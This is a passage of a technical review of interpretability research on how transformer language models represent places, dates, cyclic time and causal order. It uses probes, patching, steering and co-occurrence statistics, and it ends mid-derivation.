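# Space, Time and Cause in the Internal Representations of Transformers

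## The question and the tools for answering it

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. To make a prediction, it computes long lists of numbers from the text, and interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. One of their better-known findings comes from *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023), which recovered something like a map of the world and a timeline from these numbers in ordinary language models. But much writing is about events, which also happen in an order, and some events cause others. Whether language models represent order and cause too, and in what form, is much less settled.

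### A burst pipe

A short story shows what a transformer could represent about space, time and cause: "The kitchen floor was wet. A pipe had burst in the night. Dana slipped."

- Order of telling: wet floor, burst pipe, slip.
- Order of happening: burst pipe, wet floor, slip.
- Causal graph: burst → wet floor → slip.

A causal graph is a set of variables joined by arrows, each running from a cause to a direct effect. No arrow runs directly from the burst to the slip, because the burst made Dana slip only by wetting the floor. If someone had mopped up before she came in, the burst would not have affected whether she slipped.

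The words "in the night" give the burst a temporal position, a place on the clock or calendar. Temporal order is a relation between two events and doesn't require dates. The burst came before the slip, whatever night it was. A causal relation requires more than temporal order. If the church clock struck three just before the pipe burst, the striking came before the flood but did not cause it.

Language models have confused these things. In *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference* (2024), experimenters further trained Llama-2 models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on statements that one event preceded another, then gave them multiple-choice questions about causes. Every model inferred that the earlier event caused the later one more often than random guessing would (33.3%), and the larger models made this mistake more often. *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives*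 (2024) reports that models also judged what caused what partly by which event came first in the narrative. These models are old now, and both results concern answers rather than activations, but they show what an experimenter has to guard against. When a story tells its events in the order they happened and each event causes the next, the order of telling, the order of events and the order of causes are all the same. The burst-pipe story separates the order of telling from the other two, but separating the order of events from cause takes an example like the church clock.

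The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels. The first, association, concerns which things tend to occur together. For example, a wet kitchen floor makes a burst pipe more probable. The second, intervention, concerns what happens if somebody changes something, which Pearl writes with the operator *do*. If Dana's brother wets the floor by emptying a bucket onto it, a burst pipe is no more probable than before. So P(burst | wet) is higher than P(burst), while P(burst | do(wet)) equals P(burst). The third, counterfactuals, concerns how a case that has already happened could have gone differently. If the pipe burst and Dana slipped, would she have slipped if the pipe had held? *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025) summarises a theorem that the levels are almost always distinct, so data about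 association generally cannot settle what an intervention would do.

### How a transformer processes the story

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each. In the Llama-2 models that Gurnee and Tegmark studied, each list has between 4,096 and 8,192 entries. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens. It computes a "query" for each token, compares it with a "key" from each of the others, and copies more information from the tokens whose keys match best. The other part, a small network called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), transforms each token's numbers separately.

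Neither part overwrites what was there. Each adds its output to the running list, which researchers call the residual stream. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write it (leaving out a rescaling step), the stream after layer ℓ is

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output.

The list for one token at one layer is that token's activation, or hidden state, and can be thought of as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. After the last layer, the model turns the final activation into a probability for every possible next token. Training adjusts the model's parameters over an enormous amount of text to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Nothing in that objective is specifically about floors or pipes. If a representation of causes forms, it is because it helps predict words or because the statistics of the words already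 contained it.

A token can take in information only from itself and earlier tokens, which matters a lot for stories. The activation at "wet" is exactly the same whether the next sentence is about a burst pipe or an upset bucket. Whatever the model computes about why the floor was wet has to be in the activations at later tokens, at "burst" or "slipped" or one of the full stops. Full stops are worth checking because Gurnee and Tegmark recovered the dates of news headlines more accurately from a full stop placed after the headline than from its last word.

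### Reading a property out of the activations

The standard tool is the linear probe. A researcher runs the model on thousands of short stories, saves the activation h at a chosen token and layer, and labels each story with the property of interest, such as whether the event mentioned first also happened first. She then fits a linear function, ŷ = Wh + b, to predict the labels of some of the stories. If it also predicts the labels of the remaining stories well, the property is linearly decodable from that layer.

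However, the probe may have learned the task by itself, using the activations for little more than the identity of the words. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their real task was to tag English words by part of speech, with 45 possible tags. Their control task gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so a probe could do well only by memorising. On activations from ELMo, which is not a transformer, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity. The hidden layer reduced it from 26.0 points to 4.5 while raising accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points. Because the more powerful probe could learn even random tags well, its accuracy on the real task is weaker evidence that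 the activations encode part of speech.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to random-tag controls because the best possible solver would simply memorise the tags, and because they force a word like "love" to be always a noun or always a verb, which no real language does. That seems a fair criticism of what the control measures, but it doesn't weaken the case for having some control. Researchers now tend to design the control around the shortcut they suspect a probe could use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the experimenters moved hidden states from a written-out chain of reasoning into other runs and trained probes to predict which transfers would succeed. States from early in the chain succeeded more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's original position. To control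 for this, they shuffled the labels among states at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 real probes at the main layers beat their controls. Anyone who probes for the order of events needs the same precaution, because a probe that detects which event comes earlier in the text will look like one that detects which event happened earlier, except on stories like Dana's, where the two orders differ.

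Researchers can use a probe to find only what they have thought to label. Sparse autoencoders are meant to work without labels. These auxiliary networks convert an activation h into a much longer list z, almost all zeros, and then use z to reconstruct h, with h ≈ Dz. Training penalises the reconstruction error and the total size of the entries in z. Each column of D is a direction in activation space, called a feature, and researchers name it by looking at the texts on which it is active. They look for directions because a model may represent far more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so that single entries mean little while directions may be meaningful. In principle, a sparse autoencoder could find a feature that is active wherever a sentence explains an earlier one, even if nobody had labelled explanations.

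A feature with a neat name is a good hypothesis, but not much more. Barez and colleagues report that two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starts often share fewer than half their features. They also describe a feature for "starts with S" that failed to activate on the word "short" because a narrower feature for that word had absorbed the case. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) points out that automated descriptions of features can score well even on random structure.

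### Changing the activations

Probes and autoencoders don't show whether the model uses the information they find. To test this, researchers intervene by changing an activation during a run and seeing whether the output changes.

In activation patching the replacement comes from another run. Take a second story in which a bucket had tipped over in the night, and follow both stories with the question of why the floor was wet. Save an activation from the bucket run, insert it at the same place in the pipe run, and let the rest of the computation proceed. If M is some score of the output, such as how strongly the model favours "bucket" over "pipe", the share of the difference that the patch carries over is

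(M_patched − M_pipe) / (M_bucket − M_pipe).

A value near 1 means that the patched activation was enough to switch the answer. Activations at other places might also have been enough, and the patch may have carried only the word "bucket" rather than a representation of the cause. Each story in a better pair would mention both the pipe and the bucket, and the two stories would differ only in which object was to blame.

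Ablation means taking a direction w that a probe has found for some property, subtracting the part of the activation h that lies along it, h − (h·w / ‖w‖²)w, and measuring what gets worse. If nothing gets worse, the result is hard to interpret, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere too. Steering means adding a multiple of a direction v to the activation, h + αv, and checking whether the output shifts as predicted. If it does, the researcher has found a direction that can change the output, but Joshi and colleagues caution that it may mix several concepts or work through a route the model doesn't normally use.

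The word "causal" now has three meanings. The causal mask is the rule that tokens take in nothing from later tokens, and the common phrase "causal language model" refers only to that rule. An activation has a causal role if changing it changes the output, and the activation that supplies the capital of France can have one. The third meaning concerns causes in the world that the text describes, such as the burst that wet the floor, and the open question is about these. Many activations have causal roles, but neither that nor the causal mask bears on whether the model represents what made the floor wet.

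Pearl's levels apply to the researcher's evidence as well as to Dana's kitchen. Joshi and colleagues class a successful probe as evidence of association, and patching, ablation and steering as evidence about interventions, usually averaged over a set of prompts. A researcher needs further assumptions about what stays fixed to say what one particular output would have been. The level of the evidence can differ from the level of the model's knowledge. For example, a flawless patching experiment could provide intervention-level evidence that a model uses the fact that wet floors and slips go together, which is knowledge of an association.

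### Three claims of rising strength

Most disagreements in this area are about which of three claims an experiment supports. The weakest claim is that the information is decodable, meaning that some simple function can recover the fact that the burst preceded the slip from the activations. A held-out test and a suitable control are enough to support this claim.

A stronger claim is that the geometry of the activations mirrors the structure. For the three events, this would mean that the activations lie in an arrangement that matches the events' order, perhaps along a line with the wet floor in the middle, and that the arrangement comes from the model rather than the probe. Gurnee and Tegmark recognized that a probe could produce a map that the model doesn't contain. If a model had only a yes-or-no feature for each country, a probe trained on latitudes could weight each feature by that country's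 latitude and so place every city at the centre of its country. One way to test for this is to leave whole countries out of the probe's training and check where it places their cities.

The strongest claim is that the model uses the information, and only interventions can support it. But evidence of use doesn't show what form the information takes, because a model could answer correctly from something like a lookup table of which event preceded which, without representing time as a line. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. Part of this depends on how readers interpret verbs like "encodes", and they don't conclude that the findings themselves are unreliable.

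"World model" is another phrase that people use loosely, and Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, try to pin it down. Their definition starts with a world W, here the kitchen over one night. An observation process α turns the world into an input text; somebody tells the story. The first layers of the network, f₁, map the text to activations, and the later layers map those to an output. The network contains a world model M, say "pipe burst, floor wet", if a simple function g recovers M from the activations and a simple function φ gets the same M from the world directly:

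φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w))).

The equality only needs to hold approximately. Whether a network has a model depends on its internals, not on how good its answers are. On this view, a program that retrieves the right tic-tac-toe positions from a giant lookup table has no model of the game.

Li and colleagues then add conditions to exclude trivial cases. A world model is "learned" only if no equally simple function computes M directly from the input. Counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear model of geography, so Li and colleagues hold that it would take more work to show that the map Gurnee and Tegmark found is learned in this sense. The model is "emergent" if M can't be read just as simply from the output, which excludes a network that only reports wet floors. It is "causal" if M predicts some aspect of the network's output, which is the same as the claim of use. It may also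 be only "local", valid for some inputs and not others, which they suspect is the most anyone will find in a general-purpose system.

The definition covers states of the world and leaves the effects of actions for later work. A network that represents a burst pipe and a wet floor can satisfy every condition without representing that the first caused the second. Researchers in reinforcement learning often use "world model" in a stronger sense that includes how the state changes, and a representation of causes would need to include at least that.

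## Places and dates as coordinates

Gurnee and Tegmark tested whether language models represent where places are and when things happened. They collected roughly 187,000 names and headlines. About half were names of places in the world, the United States or New York City. The rest were historical figures with the year they died, songs, films and books with their release dates, and New York Times headlines with their publication dates. They fed each one to a model, saved the activation at its last token, and trained a linear probe on these activations to predict the latitude and longitude, or the date.

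If each row of a matrix A is the activation for one name, and each row of Y holds that name's true coordinates, the probe's weights are

Ŵ = argmin_W ‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖² = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY.

This is ridge regression. The first term is the squared error, and the second penalises large weights, with λ setting the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the probe could fit chance patterns in the training names, because it has thousands of weights for each coordinate.

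Gurnee and Tegmark did this at every layer of three Llama-2 models and six smaller models from the open Pythia family. Accuracy on unseen names rose smoothly through the first half of the layers and levelled off. Larger models did better, and Llama-2 did much better than Pythia, perhaps because it was trained on 2 trillion tokens rather than 300 billion. The table gives the results for Llama-2-70b. R² is the share of the variation in the true coordinates that the probe accounts for, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

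| Names | Number | R² | Error, ordinary test | Error, whole block left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | 0.911 | 0.071 | 0.164 (country) |
| US places | 29,997 | 0.864 | 0.121 | 0.188 (state) |
| New York City places | 19,838 | 0.359 | 0.262 | 0.433 (borough) |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | 0.835 | 0.115 | 0.119 (century) |
| Songs, films, books | 31,321 | 0.885 | 0.105 | 0.122 (decade) |
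| Headlines | 28,389 | 0.746 | 0.182 | 0.200 (year) |

The probes do worst on New York, as expected for a list that includes individual schools and bus depots. A probe with a hidden layer of 256 neurons hardly helped, raising the world score from 0.911 to 0.926 and lowering the New York score to 0.312, so the location information is encoded almost linearly. Asking the model for the latitude and longitude before giving the name also made almost no difference, so the model represents the location even when the prompt doesn't ask for it. Putting ten random tokens before the name, however, made the location noticeably harder to recover.

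### Leaving out countries and centuries

A high R² can't rule out the possibility, raised in the previous section, that the model has only a yes-or-no feature for each country and the probe supplies the geography. The last two columns of the table address this with what Gurnee and Tegmark call proximity error, which is, for each name, the fraction of all names whose predicted positions are closer to that name's true position than its own prediction is. Random guessing gives 0.5. In the ordinary test, the probe was trained on other places in the same country, while in the harder test it was trained on none of that country's places.

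If the model had only country features, the probe would have learned no weight for the missing country and would place it poorly. The error for countries more than doubled, from 0.071 to 0.164, but stayed far below 0.5. The probe tended to put a missing country in the right direction from the centre of the map but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has learned spatial features and that the probe memorises how to convert them into human coordinates. They concede that a hierarchy of yes-or-no features, including some for regions larger than a country, could produce the same result.

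The probes for dates generalized much better. Leaving a whole century of historical figures out of training raised the error only from 0.115 to 0.119. A probe trained without anyone from the fifteenth century could still place people from that century between the fourteenth and the sixteenth, as expected if the activations for dates already lie in order. Separate labels for each century would not allow this, though overlapping labels for longer periods might.

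Probes mostly still worked on kinds of entity left out of their training, but for entertainment the error rose from 0.159 to 0.271, so a date direction learned from some kinds of work carries over poorly to the others. Probes restricted to the directions along which the activations varied most needed considerably fewer directions to recover the rank order of places and dates than to recover the actual values. The order seems to be more prominent in the activations than the spacing.

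### Does the model use the map?

To look for evidence that the model uses these representations, Gurnee and Tegmark searched the MLP layers for single neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe's. They found several that individually tracked location or date. The activation of one neuron in layer 19 of Llama-2-7b had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. When they gave the model the title and creator of a famous work followed by "was written in 19" and set this neuron's activation to different values, the predicted decade changed.

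They also set single neurons to zero while the model processed Wikipedia text, and listed the ten contexts in which its predictions worsened most. For one space neuron, all ten were about climate. For another, the next word was "Europe" in five of the ten. The results for the time neurons were less clear. Only two of the ten contexts for the layer-19 neuron involved completing a date, and most of the others were titles of songs and albums. A record's release date may help predict its title, but these examples are equally consistent with a neuron that responds to pop music.

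Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of language models, accepted the results but rejected the conclusion. Text alone contains a lot of geography. Chicago and Milwaukee appear together in sentences about the Great Lakes, and researchers had been extracting rough maps from word statistics since at least 2009. The published map also put dozens of North American cities in the Atlantic. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom Marcus quotes, proposed asking the model how far one of these misplaced cities is from a correctly placed one. He was confident that the answer wouldn't reflect the misplaced position, which would mean the model isn't using that map.

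He also pointed out that the map represents longitude as a number from −180 to 180, with nothing to show that −180 and 180 are the same meridian.

The last objection is about the probe, because a linear probe trained to output a number between −180 and 180 has to treat longitude as a straight line, however the model represents it. The probe may also be why some cities were placed in the ocean. When a regression has little information, it predicts values near the average of its training data, and for a set of places skewed towards English-speaking countries that average could easily be in the ocean. Marcus's point about text is harder to answer. Gurnee and Tegmark reply that the older methods covered only a few hundred well-known cities and gave weak correlations, but that is a difference of degree. The next section covers how word statistics come to contain geographic information. Davis was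 right to demand evidence that the model uses its representations of place, and two months after the original paper a group at Harvard tried to supply some.

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, used two smaller models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. To handle the longitude problem, they trained some probes to minimise distance over the surface of the globe, which treats 180° east and 180° west as the same place. The resulting maps from GPT-Neo separated China from Japan, while maps from probes trained with ordinary squared error mixed the two. The researchers also gave GPT-Neo a city followed by "is located in the country of" and edited the city's activation at layer 12 step by step to move the probe's predicted coordinates closer to the true ones or further away.

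Editing activations to reduce the probe's error raised next-word accuracy by 0.0018, while editing them to increase the error lowered it by 0.4959, to nearly zero. Chen and colleagues suspect that the model was already doing about as well as it could, so better coordinates could add little. That may be so, but eighty steps in a direction chosen to increase the probe's error could also push an activation outside the range the model normally produces, where any prediction would suffer. Chen and colleagues found that random noise had no effect, but they tested it in a different task, in which a separate classifier named the country from GPT-Neo's last layer. When they moved Tokyo's activation towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires in that task, the scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan and China fell, but not by enough to change the answer.

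The larger problem is that the answer in both tasks is a country. If the model had only country features, editing along a latitude probe would change those features and so change the answer. The experiments are therefore decent evidence that something geographical in the activations affects the output, but they don't establish that it is a coordinate. Asking which of two towns in the same country is further north would have been a better test.

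### Objects in a scene

A model learns Tokyo's position during training, but it has to get the positions of objects in a story from the text itself. Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, gave a small Llama-3.2 model sentences such as "The cup is above the table", built from 61 objects and six relations (above, below, left, right, in front and behind). Linear probes recovered the relation almost perfectly.

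Tehenan and colleagues then asked whether the relations form a space. If they do, "below" should point the opposite way from "above", and "above and to the left" should be roughly the sum of its two parts. These predictions held well after they reduced the activations to three dimensions. In the two-dimensional scenes, the sums missed the true diagonals by 6° on average, compared with 67° in the full activation space. In the full space at layer 24, "left" and "right" were within about 15° of pointing in exactly opposite directions, but "in front" and "behind" were 84° off, so nearly at right angles. A projection can find a neat three-dimensional arrangement, but that arrangement is only part of how the model distinguishes these relations.

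The experimenters added one of the directions to the activation just before the model named where an object was. The model gave the steered answer in 74.3% of 600 trials. Steering worked in all 100 trials each for above, below and left, but in only 79 for right, 62 for in front and 5 for behind. Tehenan and colleagues suggest that "in front of" is hard to steer because it spans several tokens, but that can't explain the result for "behind", which is a single word. Where steering worked, adding a direction so late may just have made a word such as "above" more likely, without moving any object in a represented scene. To rule this out, one would have to steer a cup's position and then ask about something else, such as whether the book beside it is now above the table.

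The study covers only static scenes. Nothing in it falls, spills or moves from one place to another.

### Weekdays on a circle

Some kinds of time, such as days of the week, repeat. On a straight line with Monday at 0 and Sunday at 6, three days after Saturday is 8, which is past the end of the line. If day d is instead placed on a circle at the angle 2πd/7, adding three days is a rotation that takes Saturday to Tuesday.

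Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched for such shapes without specifying them in advance. They grouped sparse autoencoder features that pointed in similar directions and examined the shape each group formed. They found circles for the days of the week and the months in both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and for the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2 only.

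Engels and colleagues give a test for whether a feature that takes up two dimensions, such as a circle, is just two ordinary features side by side. They call a feature *reducible* if some rotation and shift splits it into parts a and b that are either statistically independent, p(a, b) = p(a)p(b), or never active together. Latitude and longitude may be independent in this way. The weekday circle fails both conditions. Its horizontal and vertical coordinates depend on each other, since a point at the far right can't also be at the top, and both are usually active at once. In practice reducibility is a matter of degree, and the researchers measure the smallest amount of information shared by any two perpendicular axes.

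They also intervened on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B while the models did arithmetic with weekdays and months, and concluded that the models use the circles to do the arithmetic. This is better evidence of use than Chen and colleagues had for the map, because the arithmetic requires the cyclic order and not just a label for each day.

Engels and colleagues reported that positions between adjacent weekdays in a model's representation are meaningful. They found that mentioning an early hour shifted a weekday's representation towards the day before, and a late hour shifted it towards the day after. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, checked this in three models and mostly disagree. They drew a smooth loop through the average activations of the seven days and moved an activation round it in equal steps at layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B. The model's output barely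 changed close to a weekday but changed fast between weekdays. Seven separate states would produce this pattern, whereas a continuous representation should produce more even changes. Part of the effect came from the weekday words competing in the output, but a weaker version remained after the researchers removed those words from the calculation.

The hour of the day shifts the activation round the loop by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases like "very rainy" shift it by about as much. When the prompt was "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", steering along the loop had almost no effect on the predicted hour, but steering along a direction outside the loop changed it by one to two hours. Llama therefore represents clock time separately from the days, and uses it. In ordinary web text, the activations also cluster at the seven days, with empty gaps between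 them.

Gupta and colleagues accept that the days lie in calendar order around a circle, but they deny that a position between two days can be read as a time between them. Gurnee and Tegmark didn't test whether a point halfway between the activations for two years represents anything in the model, so their probes may deserve a similar check.

### Years measured from the present

Years may not be evenly spaced either. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Mind*, asked twelve models to rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524, a million ratings per model. They compared the ratings with three measures of distance. One was the difference between the logarithms of the two numbers. Another counted the digits one would have to change. The third measured each year from a reference year R, and for two years on the same side of R it is

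d(i, j) = | log|R − i| − log|R − j| |.

With R at 2025, the distance between 2005 and 2015 is log 2, or about 0.69, which is about fourteen times the distance between 1815 and 1825 (about 0.05). People perceive quantities in a similar way. Under the Weber–Fechner law, a fixed difference feels smaller as the quantities get larger.

When the prompt labelled the items "numbers", the plain logarithm fitted best in nine of the twelve models and the reference-year measure in one. When it labelled them "years", the plain logarithm fitted best in two and the reference-year measure in six. The word "year" therefore changes the judgements, but the reference-year measure fits them only loosely. Among the five larger models where it fitted best, R² ranged from 0.31 to 0.63, and the smallest Llama models showed no pattern.

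The reference year is also partly an assumption. In the conference version, Li, Yang and colleagues fixed R at 2025 for every model because letting it vary generally gave uninterpretable results. A separate method, which looked for the years each model distinguished most sharply, gave 2010 for Llama-3.1-70B, 2012 for Qwen2.5-14B and 2024 for GPT-4o. It therefore seems fair to describe the reference point as "the recent past".

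In the open models, about 1% of MLP neurons responded much more strongly when the same digits followed "Year" than when they followed "Number". In the larger models, the average activity of these neurons was lowest near the present and rose roughly with the logarithm of the distance from it. Linear probes recovered the plain numerical distance in early layers and the reference-year distance in later ones. None of these experiments intervened on the neurons, so they don't establish that the neurons cause the ratings. Much of the pattern seems to come from the training text. In separate models that only turn text into vectors, distances between years also fit the reference-year measure moderately well (R² of 0.52 to 0.64). People write far more about the differences between 2005 and 2015 than about those between 2405 and 2415.

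### Straight timelines and correct answers

If a straight timeline is useful, models that have one should be better at questions about time. Bhatia, Isa and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* with 750 questions in English, German, Chinese, Arabic and Hausa, each with its dates written in four ways. Some versions used the Islamic or Chinese lunar calendar. Models had to add and subtract dates, convert between time zones, or decide whether an event came before or after a given date.

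They measured two things that might matter: how well a linear probe could recover calendar values from the activations, which they call temporal linearity, and how badly the tokeniser breaks up a date. Gemma 3's tokeniser, for example, splits the month in the Hausa date "Oktoba 10, 2034" into three meaningless pieces and the year into four separate digits.

Across models, linearity correlated with accuracy at 0.77 in English and 0.75 in Chinese, but at only 0.44 in German, 0.34 in Arabic and 0.10 in Hausa. Fragmentation's correlation with accuracy on date arithmetic was strong in Hausa (−0.97) and Arabic (−0.89) but weak in English (−0.17). In a regression over 285,000 answers, linearity was likewise the better predictor in the three languages with plenty of training text, and fragmentation in the two with less. Bhatia and colleagues infer that a well-ordered timeline can help only after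 a model has recovered the parts of a date from its tokens.

That account is sensible, but the evidence is correlational, as they acknowledge. A better-trained model might have both a straighter timeline and better answers without one causing the other. The regression partly controls for this by giving each model its own baseline. Two languages are also weak evidence for a claim about scarce training data, and the models had to answer directly, without worked examples of step-by-step reasoning. An experimenter could test for causation by bending or straightening the timeline in one model and checking whether its date arithmetic changes.

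### What a date leaves out

A model with a good timeline could use it in limited but useful ways. It could order two events with known dates by subtracting one date from the other, and it could rule out some causes, since an event in 1920 could not have caused one in 1914.

The probe's estimates of time are coarse. If the headlines were spread evenly over their eleven years, an R² of 0.746 would mean a typical error of about a year and a half. That is precise enough to tell 2011 from 2019, but not to tell whether a pipe burst a few hours before somebody slipped. The labels are also publication dates, so a headline about an anniversary is labeled with the year of the anniversary. A probe can date the headline about "socially distanced" pilgrims in Mecca from its vocabulary, even if the model doesn't represent when events happened relative to each other.

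The positions of events on a timeline do not show which caused which. The assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the outbreak of the First World War and the opening of the Panama Canal all happened in the summer of 1914, in that order. The assassination helped bring about the war but had nothing to do with the opening of the canal. A timeline marked in years puts all three at the same point, and exact dates would only show that the canal opened a little after the war began. Gurnee and Tegmark wrote that the representations they found "do not constitute a dynamic causal world model in their own right", though they hoped that such a model might be built on them.

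Most events in stories have no date. A reader knows that Dana's pipe burst before the floor got wet from the verb tense and from knowing what burst pipes do. A model can't get that order from the representation it uses for historical dates, such as the year Cleopatra died.

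## How word statistics produce circles, lines and maps

Language models place months on a circle, years on a line and cities on a rough map, although they are trained only to predict words. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace all three shapes to one statistic, how often two words appear near each other in text. They prove their results for word-embedding models, which are much simpler than transformers, and then check whether the predictions also hold for transformers.

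### From counts to vectors

A word-embedding model such as word2vec gives each word one fixed vector, whatever sentence the word appears in, and learns these vectors from pairs of nearby words. Let P_i be the frequency of word i, and P_ij the frequency with which i and j appear within a few words of each other. If words fell at random, P_ij would equal P_i P_j. The normalised co-occurrence matrix M records how far each pair departs from that:

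M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / (½(P_ij + P_i P_j)) ≈ log(P_ij / (P_i P_j)).

The expression on the right is pointwise mutual information (PMI), a standard measure of association between words. When two words appear together twice as often as chance predicts, M is 0.67 and PMI is 0.69.

Some of the same researchers had already shown that training word2vec approximately minimises ‖WWᵀ − M‖², where each row of W is one word's vector. This pushes the dot product of two words' vectors towards their entry in M. The best solution uses the eigenvectors of M, which are patterns φ, with one value per word, that M only rescales (Mφ = λφ). A model with d dimensions learns the d patterns with the largest λ, and the coordinate of word i along pattern φ is φ(i)√λ. Researchers can therefore predict the shape of the embedding from the eigenvectors of M without training a model.

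### Twelve months on a circle

The central assumption is translation symmetry, which for months means that the association between any two depends only on the interval between them. January and February should then appear together about as often, relative to chance, as November and December. Karkada and colleagues found that this is nearly true in English Wikipedia, where the association fades roughly exponentially as the interval grows.

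Write C(d) for the association between months d apart. The months' part of M is then one row repeated twelve times, shifted one place along each time. To see why such a matrix has sines and cosines as eigenvectors, apply it to the pattern cos(θm), where m is the number of the month and θ = 2πn/12 for some whole number n. The result for month m is

Σ_d C(d) cos(θ(m + d)) = cos(θm) Σ_d C(d) cos(θd) − sin(θm) Σ_d C(d) sin(θd).

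The last sum is zero, because d months forward and d months back have the same C and opposite sines. The remaining term is the original cosine times a constant, so the cosine is an eigenvector. The same steps work for the sine and give the same constant. The two patterns therefore have equal size, and plotting one against the other gives a circle.

The size of each pair depends on how fast the association fades. Karkada and colleagues let the year run from −1 to 1, which makes a month 1/6, and use e^(−Δx/σ) for the association at distance Δx, with further terms for the same month in earlier and later years. The nth pair goes round n times a year and has amplitude

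a_n = √(2σ / (1 + σ²k_n²)), with k_n = πn.

Suppose σ is 0.5, so that the association shrinks by a factor of e (about 2.7) every three months. The formula is exact only for infinitely many points on the circle, so the table also gives the exact values for twelve points.

| n | Angle between neighbouring months | a_n from the formula | a_n for twelve months | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
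| 1 | 30° | 0.54 | 0.55 | 56% |
| 2 | 60° | 0.30 | 0.32 | 19% |
| 3 | 90° | 0.21 | 0.23 | 10% |
| 4 to 6 | 120° to 180° | 0.16 to 0.11 | 0.19 to 0.17 | 15% |

Up to a scale factor shared by all the coordinates, the first pair of coordinates puts January at (0.54, 0), April at (0, 0.54), July at (−0.54, 0) and October at (0, −0.54), with the other months between them in order. The second pair goes round twice a year, so January and July land on the same point. Its variance is about a third of the first pair's because variance depends on the square of the amplitude.

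Researchers usually plot the first two principal components, the two directions with the most variance. Here they are the first pair, so the plot shows the months in a circle in calendar order. A third direction adds a wave that is high in January and July and low in April and October, which bends the circle into the shape of a Pringle. The circle stands out only because the association fades slowly. If it faded faster, with σ at 0.05, the first pair would have just 3% more variance than the second.

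The predicted shape matched both the Wikipedia embeddings and the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. "May" was the exception in the word embeddings, because it has one vector for both the month and the verb. In Gemma, "May" on its own was also out of place, but it moved back towards the circle over the layers when the prompt began "The month of the year is".

### Years, states and probes

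Because years don't wrap around, their patterns are still sines and cosines but the frequencies are no longer whole numbers. The first pattern runs from low near one end to high near the other, and the second is high in the middle and low at both ends, so plotted against each other they form a horseshoe-shaped curve. The later patterns oscillate faster and have smaller amplitudes. They explain the ripples that researchers had noticed in the curves that represent years and numbers in language models. Embeddings trained on Wikipedia follow the predicted curves except for kinks at the two world wars, which so many articles discuss that the symmetry partly breaks down.

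For places, translation symmetry means that association depends only on geographic distance. American states don't lie on an even grid, so Karkada and colleagues had no formula for the eigenvectors. They computed them numerically for the 48 contiguous states, using an association that falls exponentially with the distance between the states' centres. The leading patterns vary gradually across the country, and they found similar ones in word embeddings, a text-embedding model and Gemma. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for months, because they chose the rate of decay by eye and left out Gemma's first pattern, which picked out states with two-token names, such as West Virginia.

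If the embeddings consist of waves, it may seem odd that Gurnee and Tegmark could recover a straight-line coordinate with a linear probe. But a sum of waves can approximate a straight line. For x between −1 and 1,

x ≈ (2/π)(sin πx − ½ sin 2πx + ⅓ sin 3πx − …).

Each sine is a coordinate of the embedding, apart from its scale, so the probe only needs to supply the weights. One sine accounts for 61% of the variation in x, five for 89% and ten for 94%. Karkada and colleagues prove that for a D-dimensional concept, the squared error with r components shrinks at least about as fast as r^(−1/D), so a map needs more components than a timeline for the same accuracy. Probes on the embeddings of the years 1900 to 2020 improved at the predicted rate. This may also be why Gurnee and Tegmark needed fewer directions to recover the order of dates than to recover their values, since the slow waves give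 a rough order and accurate spacing also requires the fast ones.

### Deleting the months' links to each other

In the derivation so far, the circle depends on how often months appear together. Karkada and colleagues removed that information by setting the entries for pairs of months in M to zero, the value for unrelated words, although they describe this as removing every sentence in which two months co-occur. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions for a vocabulary of 25,000 words still placed the months on a circle in the right order. The dot products between months even came close to the original counts, which the model had no direct access to.

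Their explanation is that many other words have a season too. "Ski" goes with December more than with August, and "beach" does the reverse. Suppose that each word i has a preferred time of year t_i, and that its frequency at time t is P_i(1 + g(t − t_i)), where g is highest at zero. If the time of year is all that links two words, averaging over the year gives

P_ij = P_i P_j (1 + K(t_i − t_j)),

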